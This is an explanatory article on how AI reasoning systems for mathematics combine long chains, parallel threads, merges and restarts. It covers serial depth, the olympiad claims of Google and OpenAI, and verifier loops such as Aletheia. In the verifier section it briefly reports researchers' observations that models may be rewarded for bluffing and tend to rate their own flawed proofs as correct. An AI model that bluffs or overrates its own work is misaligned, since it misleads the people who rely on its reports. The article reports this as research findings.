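# One long chain or many threads: how AI systems reason for hours on mathematics

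## How a long run is built from chains, threads, summaries and restarts

A large language model is a program that writes text one small unit at a time, choosing each unit based on the text before it. Since 2024, developers have trained these models to write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer, and some systems now work on a single mathematics problem for hours or days. Public accounts tend to describe these runs by how long they last, but runs of the same length can involve very different kinds of work. A system may extend one argument the whole time, with each step depending on the last. It may also launch hundreds of short attempts and keep whichever succeeds, or combine the two approaches in almost any proportion.

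The structure of a run determines what its success is evidence for. More machines working in parallel could have found a proof sooner if it needed a thousand tries at a chain of a thousand steps, but not if it needed one unbroken chain of a million steps.

### Tokens, chains and context windows

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought, or chain. Each token in a chain can depend on all the earlier ones, so no machine can write the second half before the first. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on running parts of a chain in parallel, reports that better answers have therefore usually meant longer waits, and that chains on difficult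 problems can grow to hundreds of thousands or even millions of tokens.

The context window, the most text a model can take into account at once, also limits the length of a chain. Developers publish its size along with the length of the longest response the model will write in one go. Google's *Gemini models* gives both limits for the company's leading public model of mid-2025, Anthropic gives them for its Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives them for the model of that name. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup compiled from the vendors' own pages, covers the newest releases.

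| Model | Date | Context window (tokens) | Longest response (tokens) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | mid-2025 | 1,048,576 (input) | 65,536 | Google |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 200,000 | 64,000 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 (300,000 in a batch-processing beta) | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | OpenAI |
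| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | TecAdmin |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | TecAdmin |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon | November 2026 | 1,000,000 | about 64,000, or up to 1,000,000 with "long decode" | TecAdmin |

Context windows now commonly hold about a million tokens, five times what Anthropic's Opus model offered in November 2025. At least one developer, the start-up Subquadratic, advertises a larger window. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, reported the December release of the company's Savant model, and SnipVote's *SubQSavant* (2026), an entry in an automated news digest, lists the advertised window as 4 million tokens.

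Most of these models have a response limit far smaller than their window. At 50 tokens a second, a model reaches a limit of 128,000 tokens in about 43 minutes. Software can then hand the finished text back to the model and have it continue the chain until the window is full. Google has also raised the limit. *From coding to cyber defence* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it went from 64,000 tokens to 1 million for a single trajectory with Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026. The prompt still takes up room. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reports that input and output share one window in Neon, a sister model.

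Models can get worse at using the text in their context window as the amount of text grows, a decline that researchers call context rot, according to The Decoder. On MRCR v2, a test of finding hidden items in long documents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent with a million tokens to search, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 per cent. A model working through a very long chain may therefore make poor use of its early steps even when they are still in the window.

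### Four basic structures

The simplest run is a single chain:

> problem → one chain → answer

Everything the model has worked out, including the dead ends, stays in its context window. The chain stops when the model reaches an answer or the window is full.

Several chains can also work on the same problem at once, and each is then a thread. In the plainest arrangement the threads exchange nothing, and the system picks a winner at the end:

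> problem → thread 1 | thread 2 | … | thread n → select one → answer

In selection, or best-of-n, the system runs several independent threads and picks one result. If the answer is a number, it can take a majority vote. Two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely match word for word, so choosing among proofs requires a judge or a verifier (a model or program that checks a proposed solution and reports errors). Zhang and colleagues point out that independent threads share no intermediate work and that much of what they write is redundant.

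Threads can instead pool what they have found and carry on:

> problem → n threads → merge → n threads → merge → … → answer

One cycle of threads and merging is a round. A merge may combine the threads' full output into one text or condense it into short messages, and the next round starts from the result. If one thread proves a useful lemma in the second round, every thread can use it in the third. PaCoRe, a system that Zhang and colleagues discuss, runs several such rounds and passes messages between them. Google describes its Deep Think mode as "parallel thinking", which fits repeated rounds and plain selection equally well.

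The remaining structure has one thread but several chains in succession:

> problem → chain → summary → new chain → summary → new chain → … → answer

When the window is nearly full, or an approach seems exhausted, the system replaces its reasoning so far with a short text and starts a new chain from the problem and that text. Commercial products do this routinely. Anthropic's version, called compaction, automatically summarises older context before the window fills, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* describes the larger window as "meaning fewer compactions and more of the conversation kept intact", which implies that each compaction loses something.

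These structures can be nested. An agent is a model that runs in a loop and can use tools or send messages. It may restart from its own summaries many times while it directs other agents that do the same. Google already sells a version of this arrangement. TecAdmin notes that in Google's developer tool Antigravity, Gemini 4 Neon can direct parallel agents that run on the faster Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

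### Trying whole solutions and splitting the problem

Parallel threads may each attempt the whole problem, which Zhang and colleagues call trial parallelism, or each take a piece of it, which they call subtask parallelism. In subtask parallelism, the final answer needs every branch (an AND relation), as when a geometry solution computes two distances separately and then combines them in one formula. In trial parallelism, the branches test competing ideas, and one good idea may be enough (an OR relation). Selecting from independent threads, as best-of-n does, is pure trial parallelism. Parason, the system in the paper, instead joins the text of all its trial branches into the continuing chain, so the model can still draw on the failed ones.

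The paper's example is a puzzle that asks for 24 from the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10. The model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a single chain that tried one expression after another. It tried 10 × (9 − 6) − 9 = 21, then 9 × (10 − 6) − 9 = 27, and after several more failures found 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9 = 24. None of the failed calculations fed into the next, so a system could have run them all at once. Parason's version of the chain sorts eight attempts into three groups that run side by side. Zhang and colleagues label the groups subtasks, but the answer needed only one of them, so by the paper's definition they look more like trials. Classifying a branch is partly a matter of judgement, so the paper's statistics depend partly on judgement too.

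Those statistics still give some idea of what long chains contain. The team classified the parallelisable steps in the reasoning of nine models, using the first 100 problems from each of two collections. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, trials made up between 50.6 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 76.1 per cent (GPT-5.5) of these steps. On the mathematics collection OpenMathReasoning, the range was 37.1 to 68.5 per cent, and every model had a higher share of trials on the harder set. The evidence is weaker for the four commercial models because their developers hide the full reasoning, so the team had to count from summaries, which may compress or omit failed attempts. Even so, a long chain on a hard problem can consist largely of separate attempts made one after another.

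### Total work, width and serial depth

Three quantities describe the shape of a run. Total work is the number of tokens generated across all threads. Width is the number of threads running at the same time. Serial depth is the number of tokens on the longest path in which each step depends on the previous one. The idea of depth comes from parallel computing. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines it as the length of the critical path under unbounded parallelism, which is the part of a computation that extra hardware cannot shorten.

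Suppose a system runs n threads of L tokens each, merges their results, and repeats this for k rounds. Then

total work = n × k × L

serial depth ≈ k × L

The width n drops out of the second formula because threads in the same round run in parallel. With 16 threads of 100,000 tokens in each of five rounds, total work is 8 million tokens and serial depth is about 500,000. If a system instead used the 8 million tokens for 80 independent threads of 100,000 tokens and a single selection, its depth would be only 100,000. The formula is approximate because threads differ in length, so each round adds the length of its longest thread, and because the text the system writes while merging also adds to the depth. If each merge in the first example takes 3,000 tokens, the depth rises from 500,000 to 515,000.

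A parallel run can be deep. Sixteen threads that merge after every round can build an argument five rounds long, with each round starting from the conclusions of the last, but they cannot pass on everything. A single thread that restarts from summaries (the case n = 1) has the same limit. Ten chains of 90,000 tokens have a serial depth of about 900,000, yet a 2,000-token summary is only about 2 per cent as long as the chain it summarises. Serial depth does not reflect how much information passes between chains. If a summary includes a proven lemma, the next chain can build on it. If it records only that one approach failed, the next chain starts close to where the first began, and the nominal depth overstates the run's progress.

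Ten restarts from the bare problem, with no summary carried over, are ten independent attempts run one after another, which is best-of-ten on one machine. Their serial depth is that of the longest single attempt, 90,000 tokens, even though they take as long to run as one chain of 900,000 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model with 8 billion parameters to write its reasoning in parallel branches and tested it on AIME 2024, an American contest for strong school students. On the six hardest problems, the model generated about 50,300 tokens per problem, of which 29,000 lay on the longest path, a ratio of total tokens to longest path of 1.73. The gain in running time was smaller, a factor of 1.47, with 487 seconds for parallel execution against 716 for sequential. When they capped the longest path at 8,192 tokens, a version of the model rewarded for using subtasks solved 60.3 per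 cent of the AIME problems, against 41.8 per cent for the version without this reward. At a cap of 24,576 tokens, the gap narrowed to 75.7 against 70.2 per cent. Much of the depth in these chains was therefore unnecessary, at least for short-answer contest problems and a small model. Zhang and colleagues also say that one kind of branch, trials, improves accuracy and the other, subtasks, improves speed, but their results show little difference between the two. At the same reward strength, rewarding trials gave an average accuracy of 84.7 per cent and a ratio of 1.71, while rewarding subtasks gave 84.2 per cent and 1.73.

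The ratio of total work to longest path describes the shape of a run, but it overstates how much the parallel form saves over a single chain. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) measures both the ratio and the saving for an earlier system of the same type. On AIME 2025, the system's total work was 1.18 times its longest path, but an ordinary sequential model's chain was only 1.03 times as long as that path. The threads cannot see one another's text and repeat work, and the system uses more tokens to write outlines for them, so a parallel run includes work that a single chain would not do.

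Counting depth in tokens leaves out the layers inside the model, which must run in order to compute each token. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) works out the depth for a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. During training the model processes the whole text at once, in 96 steps. To write the same text it must produce one token at a time, which takes 32,768 × 96 = 3,145,728 steps. A thread can therefore read a long merged text from other threads while adding almost no depth, but each token it then writes adds more. There are theorems on both sides of the question of how much this depth matters for what a model can compute.

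### A session of four and a half hours

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, has become a standard test for AI systems. Contestants get two sessions of 4.5 hours, with three problems in each. In the 16,200 seconds of one session, a model writing a single stream of text at 50 tokens a second would produce 810,000 tokens, or roughly 490,000 to 650,000 English words by Google's rule of thumb. At 200 tokens a second, it would produce 3.24 million tokens.

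The lower speed is close to that of a current flagship model. CloudPrice's price and performance listing, *Claude Opus 5*, showed 43.9 tokens a second two days after the model's release, and CloudPrice later showed 52.6. The higher speed represents faster services such as Anthropic's optional fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2, which runs at up to 2.5 times the normal output speed, according to TecAdmin.

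At 50 tokens a second, an unbroken chain for the whole session would fit inside one of the million-token windows of 2026, with about a fifth of it to spare. The chain would be more than six times as long as a 128,000-token response limit allows, so it would need continuations or Google's long decode. At 200 tokens a second, no window in the table is large enough. The chain would fill a window of 1.05 million tokens in under an hour and a half and need at least four such windows, with summaries or some other handover between them. Only the 4 million tokens that Subquadratic advertises would hold it. Public models had less room in 2025. At 50 tokens a second, a single chain would have filled the 200,000-token window of Claude Opus 4.5 after 67 minutes and reached Gemini 2.5 Pro's response limit after 22. Developers can run internal systems with limits that they do not publish.

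At the lower speed, a system could spend the full 810,000 tokens on each of the three problems if it worked on them at the same time, but only 270,000 on each if it worked on them in turn.

Even at a fixed 50 tokens a second, with all 4.5 hours given to one problem, the token count varies widely with the structure of the run. The runs below all last exactly one session, and the half-hour chains in them are 90,000 tokens long.

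| Run | Total work | Serial depth | Most text one chain must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unbroken chain | 810,000 | 810,000 | 810,000 |
| Nine half-hour chains, joined by summaries | 810,000 | about 810,000 | 90,000 plus a summary |
| Nine half-hour attempts, nothing carried over | 810,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| 32 threads for the whole session, one selected | 25.9 million | 810,000 | 810,000 |
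| 32 threads, nine half-hour rounds with merging | 25.9 million | about 810,000 | 90,000 plus the merged results |
| 32 threads, 288 half-hour attempts in all, one selected | 25.9 million | 90,000 | 90,000 |

"It thought for hours" is true of every row, but total work differs by a factor of 32 across the rows, and would differ by more if the system ran more threads. Serial depth differs by a factor of nine. The phrase also leaves out what passed from one chain to the next. It doesn't determine the number of tokens in any single stream either, because the hours include time when a program is checking a proof or an agent is waiting for another to finish.

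Zhang and colleagues cite AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal proofs, as an example of the delays in sequential reasoning because it took up to three days on some problems of the 2024 olympiad. But AlphaProof spent that time searching over many candidate proofs, and no single chain lasted three days. To place a run in the table, a developer would have to publish the number of threads, the length of the longest one, and the text the system carried across each merge or restart.

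## What Google and OpenAI have said about their olympiad systems

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had reached the gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Both systems solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, the threshold for gold. Neither announcement gave the number of threads, the length of the longest one or the text that passed between them. Staff at both companies, who know the designs better than outsiders do, did describe in words how their systems worked.

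### The results and the time limit

Google's 2024 system scored 28 points. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check a proof, and the computation took two to three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that in 2025 an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think worked in ordinary language from the official problem texts and finished within the 4.5-hour limit. The olympiad's coordinators graded its proofs by the criteria they use for students. Google notes that they reviewed only the answers and did not validate the system, its processes or the underlying model, so Google is the only source for the time taken and the method.

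OpenAI ran its model on the problems itself instead of entering the competition, and the researcher Alexander Wei posted the results on X on 19 July, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), the model worked in two sessions of 4.5 hours without tools or internet access. OpenAI hired three former olympiad medallists to grade each proof, and they agreed on every one. Of the 630 students who took part, 26 scored higher than the model.

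If the companies kept to the time limit, a model writing 50 tokens a second could produce at most 810,000 tokens in a single thread. But the developers may have run these unreleased models faster than that, and the limit doesn't restrict the number of threads.

### Google's account of parallel thinking

Luong and Lockhart credit the result partly to a technique they call parallel thinking, in which the model explores and combines several possible solutions at the same time "rather than pursuing a single, linear chain of thought". This is the most direct public statement about the structure of either system. It rules out both a single unbroken chain and a single thread that keeps restarting from its own summaries.

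The word "combine" suggests that threads shared what they had found, since a system that ran independent attempts and kept the best one would explore several solutions without combining them. But a blog post is less precise than a specification, and this one could be using the word loosely for a judge that reads several finished attempts and writes up an answer.

A second Google post, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025), announced a version for paying customers that August. It describes a model that generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them "over time" before giving an answer. This wording suggests repeated rounds in which threads see one another's ideas, but it is also compatible with threads that revise only their own ideas until a single merge at the end.

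In the same post, Google says it extended the model's thinking time and used new training techniques to encourage it to use "extended reasoning paths". Deep Think probably runs longer threads as well as more of them. Google does not say how much each contributed to the improvement. It also does not say whether one model splits its own reasoning into branches, as Parason does, or a separate program launches several copies of the model. BusinessGhana's *Google rolls out Gemini Deep Think AI* (2025) calls Deep Think a "multi-agent model" and says such systems have several agents work on a question in parallel and use much more computing power. Google's posts describe parallel thinking but do not call Deep Think multi-agent, so the article is not a second source on the design.

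Google published one number that bears on the length of a thread. Willison, in *Deep Think in the Gemini app*, quotes the model card for the public version, which gives a maximum text output of 192,000 tokens, almost three times the 65,536 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model it runs on. At 50 tokens a second, a single stream would take 64 minutes to reach the limit. The limit could apply to the written answer, to the reasoning in one thread or to all the threads combined, and it measures the length of a thread only in the second case.

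Google also reported that the olympiad version took hours on a complex problem, while the public version was faster but reached only bronze level on the same 2025 problems in Google's internal tests. The drop from gold to bronze would be good evidence of how structure affects performance if Google had disclosed what it cut to make the public version faster. It could have used fewer threads, shorter threads or fewer rounds. Google calls the public model a "variation" of the other, so the training may differ too.

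Outside testing has not settled the matter, because testers who see only the answers cannot tell how many threads produced them. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, found the public version better than earlier models at using background knowledge and at precise calculation, but limited in creativity.

Besides using parallel thinking, Google made several other changes to its gold-medal system, according to Luong and Lockhart's post. It trained the model with new reinforcement learning techniques (methods that reward successful behaviour) on data about multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, gave it a curated collection of good solutions, and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. Google did not publish a result for the same model with parallel thinking switched off, so readers can't tell from the post how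 much the threads contributed.

### OpenAI's account of thinking for hours

Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the posts on X in which OpenAI's researchers announced their system. Wei credited advances in reinforcement learning and in "test-time compute scaling", or using more computation while the model works on an answer. His colleague Noam Brown wrote that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, thought for seconds and Deep Research, its research assistant, for minutes, while the new model "thinks for hours". He also said that it used its thinking more efficiently.

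The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* described a model that reasoned consistently for hours at a time, which is close to the natural picture of one chain that had grown from seconds to hours. The article also mentioned hints that the system might be multi-agent.

Brown confirmed those hints in the Sequoia Capital interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The host, Sonya Huang, noted that two of her guests worked on OpenAI's multi-agent team and asked what part multi-agent systems had played. Brown replied that besides having the model think for a very long time, the work had "involved scaling up parallel compute" and so had "a multi-agent component". He said the team probably could not go into much detail about the exact techniques.

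His answer indicates that the system ran more than one thread, and that OpenAI regarded long thinking and parallel work as separate and had increased both. It is less clear whether the threads exchanged anything. "Multi-agent" often refers to agents that send each other messages, but BusinessGhana's definition requires only that several agents work on one question side by side, which a best-of-n system would satisfy.

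The interview also changes how to read OpenAI's claims about test-time compute, which a developer can increase by letting each thread run longer, running more threads, or both. When Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the core team, used the term in the Scientific American interview, the magazine added a bracketed note defining it as how long the model could think before answering, which covers only longer threads. Hsu said the scaling had produced surprising gains on an internal test set, but she gave no numbers, and Brown named parallel compute as one of the ways the team had scaled up. Her remark is therefore weak evidence that longer chains produced the gains.

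The three researchers said they started the first session at about one in the morning, and that Wei and Hsu stayed up to watch. Wei could read the model's partial progress as it worked. Brown said he could follow its confidence without understanding the mathematics, because the word "good" appeared often when things were going well and there were many question marks when they were not. Hsu recalled that on problem six the team saw a lot of remarks such as "Seems hard" and "No progress". These remarks could be status reports from many threads, but a single chain that keeps trying new approaches might also contain them.

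The model ended its work on problem six with "No answer". A single thread could have concluded that it had no proof, or a verifier could have rejected every candidate from the threads. Wei attributed the response to the model's ability to recognise when it did not know something, which is consistent with either explanation. Hsu said the team had used a lot of compute on the problem. Either many parallel attempts or longer reasoning failed to find the right idea, depending on whether most of that compute went into extra threads or longer chains. Wei said the problem had a very narrow path to a proof, and that models were better at problems made of many small steps than at those needing a leap of insight.

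OpenAI published its proofs, and Brown said the team chose to post the model's original text even though a rewritten version would have been easier to read. Some of the proofs run to five or ten pages. At 500 words a page, that is at most about 8,300 tokens, or one per cent of what a single thread could write in a session at 50 tokens a second. OpenAI's staff watched the work that led up to the proofs, but the company did not release it.

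### The two descriptions side by side

| | Google's Gemini Deep Think | OpenAI's experimental model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Two sessions of 4.5 hours; "thinks for hours" |
| More than one thread | Yes, "parallel thinking" | Yes, "parallel compute" |
| Threads share results | Probably; the model can "explore and combine" solutions | Not stated; "a multi-agent component" |
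| Width | Not given | Not given |
| Number of rounds | Not given | Not given |
| Length of each thread | Not given | Not given |
| Method of merging or selecting | Not given | Not given |
| Tokens used | Not given | Not given |
| Who graded the proofs | Olympiad coordinators | Three former medallists hired by OpenAI |
| Source | Luong and Lockhart | Willison; Sequoia Capital |

Google's and OpenAI's descriptions both rule out a single thread for a 4.5-hour run. Google's probably also rules out simply selecting from independent threads, which leaves some arrangement of threads and merges. OpenAI's is consistent with all three 32-thread runs set out earlier for a single session. The serial depth of those runs ranges from 90,000 to about 810,000 tokens.

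Neither company said whether its system worked on a session's three problems at once or one after another, so the possible depth of reasoning on each problem is uncertain by a further factor of three.

### What the "reasoning time horizon" measures

Wei wrote in his announcement that the "reasoning time horizon" of AI systems had advanced from 0.1 minutes on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, to 1 minute on the MATH benchmark, 10 minutes on AIME and 100 minutes on the olympiad. These are the times that strong human solvers need for the problems, and Wei qualified the first figure with "for top humans". People have often mistaken them for how long the machine thinks.

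Wei explained the arithmetic in both interviews. Someone good at mathematics reads and solves a school problem in a second or two. AIME gives contestants three hours for 15 problems, and the olympiad gives them 4.5 hours for three, or 90 minutes each. The 90 minutes is an average allowance, and a contestant may spend much of it on dead ends, on writing up or on a problem they never solve.

In the Sequoia interview, Huang treated the numbers as the time models spend reasoning. She introduced the guests by saying that models had gone from reasoning about mathematics for a tenth of a minute to around a hundred minutes, and later asked what went wrong as inference time grew over the same range. Taken literally, her version implies a chain of about 300,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second. Wei's 100 minutes doesn't imply any chain length, because it doesn't depend on how long a system ran or how many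 threads it used.

The researchers also sometimes blurred the distinction between human and machine time. Wei estimated that a research result takes a mathematician around 1,500 hours, a thousand times as long as an olympiad problem. Brown used the same number for machines when he discussed the difficulty of testing future models, saying that a model that thinks for 1,500 hours also takes 1,500 hours to evaluate. Wei's estimate would apply to machines only if they needed as much time as people do.

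Google's results show that the time a system spends on a problem is only loosely connected to the problem's human time horizon. Google's systems took two to three days on the olympiad problems in 2024 and at most 4.5 hours a session in 2025. Machine time fell by roughly a factor of ten, but the "reasoning time horizon" did not change, because the problems had the same human time horizon in both years.

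### How far to trust the statements

The speakers had direct knowledge, since Luong and Lockhart led Google's effort and Wei, Hsu and Brown were the core of OpenAI's. They also had reasons to disclose selectively. Google's August post promoted a subscription that cost 250 dollars a month. Huang recalled on air that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pitched to Sequoia Capital, a venture-capital firm, in 2021. She opened the programme with the hope that reasoning would grow to hundreds of thousands of hours and solve some of humanity's greatest problems. Both companies also had competitors who would have liked to know the details.

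The OpenAI announcements that Willison quotes mention hours of thinking and test-time compute, but not parallel threads. The threads came up in the Sequoia interview because the host asked, so it would have been wrong to treat the earlier omission as evidence of a single long chain. A company's description of its own design deserves much more weight than an omission, especially when the description is specific and suggests that the result took more compute. Google's statement about not following a single chain and Brown's remark about parallel compute both meet that standard, and each company had its own reasons for what it revealed. On this evidence, I would accept that both systems used parallel threads, but not any estimate of how many.

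The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus asked OpenAI at the time how the model's architecture differed from its predecessors', what each problem had cost and what data it was trained on. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had not disclosed those details.

The mathematician Terence Tao raised a more general objection in July 2025, using an analogy to human contestants. He described two changes to the rules that could let students who might not reliably win a bronze medal win gold. In the first, the six students on a national team work on a problem together and share their partial progress and dead ends. In the second, all six hand in solutions and the team leader submits only the best. The first case corresponds to threads that merge their results, and the second to best-of-n selection. Tao said he would not comment on AI results that companies reported themselves without disclosing the method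 in advance.

Such rules may matter little to someone who just wants a proof. Software, unlike a student, can run in a hundred copies, and a proof is equally correct whichever way a system found it. That is a fair defence of the companies' claim to have built capable systems, but it doesn't show whether the capability came from long serial reasoning, because Tao's two cases would produce the same score with very different amounts of it.

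Google and OpenAI could have disclosed more about their systems. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) described a system for the same problems within days of the contest. Google has since published research papers on related systems, including Aletheia, a mathematical research agent.

### The 2026 olympiad

A year later, the scores had risen and the companies said even less about how their systems were structured. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote (also known as Xiaohongshu), had scored 42 out of 42. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the same score for Huawei's Celia system. After the students had finished, the companies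 received the problems and had a set time to submit solutions.

RedNote did disclose one rule that bears on structure, a ban on human intervention. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), the ban covered hints, edits to the answers and any choice by a person among several of the system's solutions. This rules out a person acting as Tao's team leader, but it still allows a system to run many threads and have a verifier or another model choose among them. The newspaper adds that neither company had published enough technical detail to compare model sizes, computing resources or numbers of attempts.

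Other reports of perfect scores from 2026 are harder to use. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and reported 42 points for each. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that AI agents based on Claude graded those solutions, whereas the olympiad's organisers graded Huawei's and RedNote's. The press accounts of his test omit how many times each model tried a problem.

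Google's 2025 description may not fit its newer models. Google raised its response limit with Gemini 4 Argon, which made a much longer single chain technically possible, with or without parallel threads. RedNote said in July 2026 that it would soon release dots-note-3.0 openly. Outsiders could then measure how long the model's chains run on the six problems, but to reconstruct the company's olympiad run they would also need any program that launched the threads and chose among their answers.

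## Mathematical systems whose design has been published

Some developers have published papers on how their mathematical systems work, and these fill in part of what the olympiad announcements left out. Most of the systems share a pattern, the generate-verify-revise loop. One call to a model writes a proof, another looks for errors in it, and another repairs it:

> problem → draft → error report → new draft → error report → … → answer

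Extra passes through the loop add serial depth, and parallel drafts add width. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to reporting the number of drafts and passes, the length of each thread and the text carried between passes. Google's papers omit most of these details.

### A verifier that can send the work back to the start

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on top of Deep Think. Its Generator writes solutions, its Verifier checks them and its Reviser edits them. The three run in turn until the Verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit, which Feng and colleagues do not give.

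*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) includes a flowchart of what happens after the Verifier checks a solution. A correct solution becomes the final output. If the solution needs minor fixes, the Reviser edits it and sends it back to the Verifier. If it has a critical flaw, the run returns to the Generator and starts again.

Two Aletheia runs of the same length can therefore have very different depths. A draft revised nine times is about ten times as deep as a single draft, but ten fresh drafts are no deeper than one if the Generator receives nothing from the failed ones. The flowchart does not show whether the Generator receives the rejected solution or the Verifier's report.

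The number of threads inside each step is also unpublished. Feng and colleagues write that each of the three parts manages its own set of calls to a Gemini base model, but they don't say how many calls. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, a newsletter article, notes that all three parts use Deep Think, so each call may run several threads. The article lists Deep Think's output limit as 65,000 tokens, which may not cover the reasoning behind a proof.

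Feng and colleagues separated the Verifier from the Generator because a well-prompted model that sees only the finished solution, without the reasoning that produced it, catches flaws it missed while writing. They suggest that training may reward the model for guessing or bluffing, or that a long reasoning trace may mislead it by making a wrong conclusion look more probable. If the second explanation is right, a single unbroken chain becomes more prone to this error as it grows, and breaking it helps even when the context window isn't full. Feng and colleagues do not test the two explanations against each other. Shao and colleagues noticed something similar in a different model. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws.

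A separate verifier still makes many mistakes. In December 2025, Google ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's questions, and the agent returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. Mathematicians could mark 200 of them as right or wrong. They found 137 fundamentally flawed, so the loop had stopped on a bad proof in about two thirds of these cases. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Aletheia was using an early base model, which Feng and colleagues call substantially weaker than its January 2026 successor. The length of an Aletheia run therefore depends on how strict its Verifier is as well as on how much reasoning the problem needs.

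### A long chain of checks after parallel exploration

In February 2026, Google researchers and academic collaborators published *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026), a set of case studies in which they used an advanced version of Deep Think on open problems, mostly in theoretical computer science. The paper describes the system's first stage, parallel thinking, in nearly the same words as Google's olympiad announcement. The researchers added a "long linear chain of interactive verification calls" at the output to deepen the reasoning and check the result many times.

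This is an unusually direct statement that a developer added serial work to a parallel system to increase its depth. The description does not give the number of branches, calls or tokens, but a chain of this kind can greatly increase serial depth with little extra total work. Suppose 32 parallel threads of 90,000 tokens each explore a problem, and 20 verification calls of 10,000 tokens each then run one after another. The checks raise total work by 7 per cent, from 2.88 million to 3.08 million tokens, but more than triple the serial depth, from 90,000 to 290,000 tokens.

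The added depth consists of checking, though, and checking extends an argument only when it leads to a repair. If all 20 calls find nothing wrong, they only increase confidence in a proof that already existed. The word "interactive" suggests that the system acts on the replies, but Woodruff and colleagues do not describe how.

One of their cases shows that dependent checks can be useful. The researchers asked a model to review a preprint that claimed a breakthrough in cryptography. As instructed, the model wrote a first review, checked its findings for faults it had made up, and then refined the argument. It found a fatal flaw that earlier human reviewers had missed. The preprint defined a property in its perfect form, but its construction achieved only a statistical version. Woodruff and colleagues write that standard prompts often gave superficial reviews.

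Most of their results came from conversations in which a researcher corrected errors and suggested the next step, and experts checked the output. The case studies therefore can't show how much the automatic chain contributed.

### Agents that work on parts of a project

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, *AI co-mathematician*, 2026) spreads the loop over a group of agents. A project coordinator talks to the user and starts parallel workstreams. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which works one step at a time, for example by searching the literature, having a coding agent write a program, calling Deep Think for a proof or updating a report. The agents share files and send one another messages.

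The width varies because a goal can have one workstream or several, and the project coordinator can add more at any point. Some workstreams have to wait for others. In the paper's walkthrough, the user wants an upper bound on the area of a "sofa" that can turn corners both to the left and to the right. One workstream develops the theory and a program library, and another starts the final search only after the library is finished. The serial depth of the project is therefore at least the combined depth of these two workstreams.

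Several AI reviewers then examine each report, and the same reviewers return each round until all of them approve. If the coordinator can't satisfy them, it passes the problem upwards and the system marks the workstream as unfinished. The system also keeps a record of failed attempts so that later workstreams can use them.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions in group theory. The problem is whether every finite group has a presentation (a description by generators and relations) that would define an infinite group if any one relation were removed. The system set up one workstream to prove this and another to disprove it. The coordinator of one workstream had a program search for presentations without this property, and it found two. The coordinator turned these into a general method of producing such presentations,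 but noted that this did not refute the original statement, because the same groups could have other presentations with the property. It sent a report with a sharper conjecture for review. One of the reviewers spotted a method that could prove the original statement, and the workstream switched to writing up that proof. A reviewer later found a gap in the proof, Lackenby saw how to fill it, and the system completed the argument.

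The text passed between these rounds listed errors, but it also included a reviewer's new idea that reversed the direction of the work. A person supplied the last step. The steps depended on one another, but no single chain of thought contained them all.

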